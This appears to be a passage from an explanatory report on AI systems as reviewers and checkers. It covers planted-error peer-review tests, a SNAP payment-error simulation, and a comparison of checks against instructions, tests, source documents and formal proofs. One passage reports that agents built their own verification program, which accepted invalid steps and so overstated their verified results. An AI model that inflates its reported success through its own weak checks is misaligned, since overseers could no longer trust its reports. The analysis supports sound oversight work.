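In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by altering some passages and deleting others. The best of 11 AI systems, a version of GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors, and the worst, a commercial review tool, caught 30. All 11 systems together caught 93. Running the same model again found nothing new, so the gain came from using different systems.

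This looks more encouraging than the experiments with panels of judges, partly because the reviewers are searching for errors rather than voting. An error that one reviewer finds counts even if the other ten miss it, whereas a mistaken majority outvotes a lone correct judge.

But the systems still missed some of the same errors. Seven of the 100 errors got past all 11 systems, and all seven were deletions. If the systems' misses had been independent, the chance of an error getting past all 11 would have been about one in 6,500. One deletion removed a paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took, and no system flagged the omission. Missing details also did the most harm in the experiments with damaged task descriptions, so AI reviewers may be worst at catching the most harmful flaws in instructions.

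Pooling the reviews creates work for people, because the 11 systems made more than 3,600 comments on ten papers, including duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many comments were wrong. Many could be right, since the papers already had faults before anyone planted errors in them. Litvak also used an AI model to judge which comments matched a planted error, with only spot checks by a person. In a similar test that Litvak cites, across eight research fields, the best setup found 71.6% of planted errors, though newer models may find more.

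*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates how AI review could help the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states with payment errors of 6% or more of benefits will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. Staff can reduce errors by rechecking applications, but they don't have time to recheck them all.

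The simulation compared three ways for staff to use their time. They could search the applications a statistical model rated riskiest, check specific discrepancies an AI system had flagged, or do both, working through the flags first and then searching the riskiest applications without flags. Of the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia, 27 started at or above 6%.

| Method | Brought below 6%, out of 27 |
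|---|---|
| AI flags alone | 19 |
| Risk ratings and ordinary review | 25 |
| Both combined | 26 |

Where both risk-based and combined review reached the target, risk-based review typically cost about seven times as much as combined review. This difference follows largely from the assumptions. Checking a flag takes five minutes, 80% of flags are real, and staff correct 80% of the real errors they check, so an hour's work corrects about 7.7 errors. An ordinary check of one part of an application, such as earned income, takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time, so an hour's work would correct only three errors even if every part contained one.

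AI flags alone fell short because Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI system could not detect information missing from the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. Flags alone were enough in all 27 places when the simulated system could detect such omissions, but in only 14 when it could detect fewer kinds of error than in the main version. Combined review worked in at least 25 places in both cases, so it is the safer choice for a state that doesn't yet know what its AI system will miss.

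No AI system read a real application for this study. The simulation also gives an ordinary check a 50% chance of correcting unreported income, which seems high unless the reviewer contacts the applicant or an employer. Otherwise, a person reading the file is missing the same information as the AI system.

### What does the check compare the work with?

An AI reviewer given only the instruction can find work that departs from it or contradicts itself. Finding a mistake in the instruction usually requires an outside source, such as a signed contract. The same model can do either job, depending on what it is given to compare the work with.

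| What the work is compared with | Errors the check can reveal | What it leaves for a person |
|---|---|---|
| The same instruction | Slips, contradictions, ignored requirements | Mistakes in the instruction; readings that agent and reviewer share |
| Tests written by the agent | Crashes and departures from the agent's own reading | Whether that reading is right |
| Hidden tests written by someone else | Departures from what the test writer wanted | Behaviour that nobody thought to test |
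| Source documents | Wrong facts and figures, even if they came from the instruction | Whether the documents are current and complete |
| Formal proof | Any invalid step | Whether the proved statement is the one that matters |

The most evidence for this distinction comes from software. In BOBA-Bench, whether finished code passed the agent's own tests barely predicted whether it would pass the hidden tests, which Cuadron and Gupta had based on the developers' work.

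A *formal proof* goes further than a test because a program checks every step of the argument. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* calls this the strongest form of mechanical check, since nobody has to read the proof to know that it is valid. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. If an agent's instruction contains an old interest rate, every report would still use that rate, even with a valid proof that the agent calculated interest as instructed.

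A mechanical check can also be faulty, especially if the agents that did the work wrote it. In the same project, agents built a program to check their results on 289 optimization problems, and reported verified results for 269 of them. Another AI review then found that the program had accepted steps it should have rejected. Only 188 of the results passed a recheck, although none of the others turned out to be false. The AI review was useful because it examined the checking program instead of relying on its verdict.

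Most office work can't be checked with formal proofs or hidden tests, but it can often be checked against source documents. The company could give an AI reviewer each customer's contract and invoices, but not the supervisor's instruction, and ask it to calculate the interest itself. Its figure would differ from the one in the first report that used the old rate. The supervisor would then have to check the contract, because someone who still believes the old rate is correct might dismiss the flag as a false alarm.

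Even then, both the agent and the reviewer could be right about every figure in a report that the company should not send. For example, a manager may have agreed by phone to waive a customer's interest, or the customer may be disputing the debt and a demand for payment would make matters worse. If nobody has written this down, the reviewer cannot discover it by checking the report against the files. Someone who knows the customer and what the reports are for has to decide whether to send the report.
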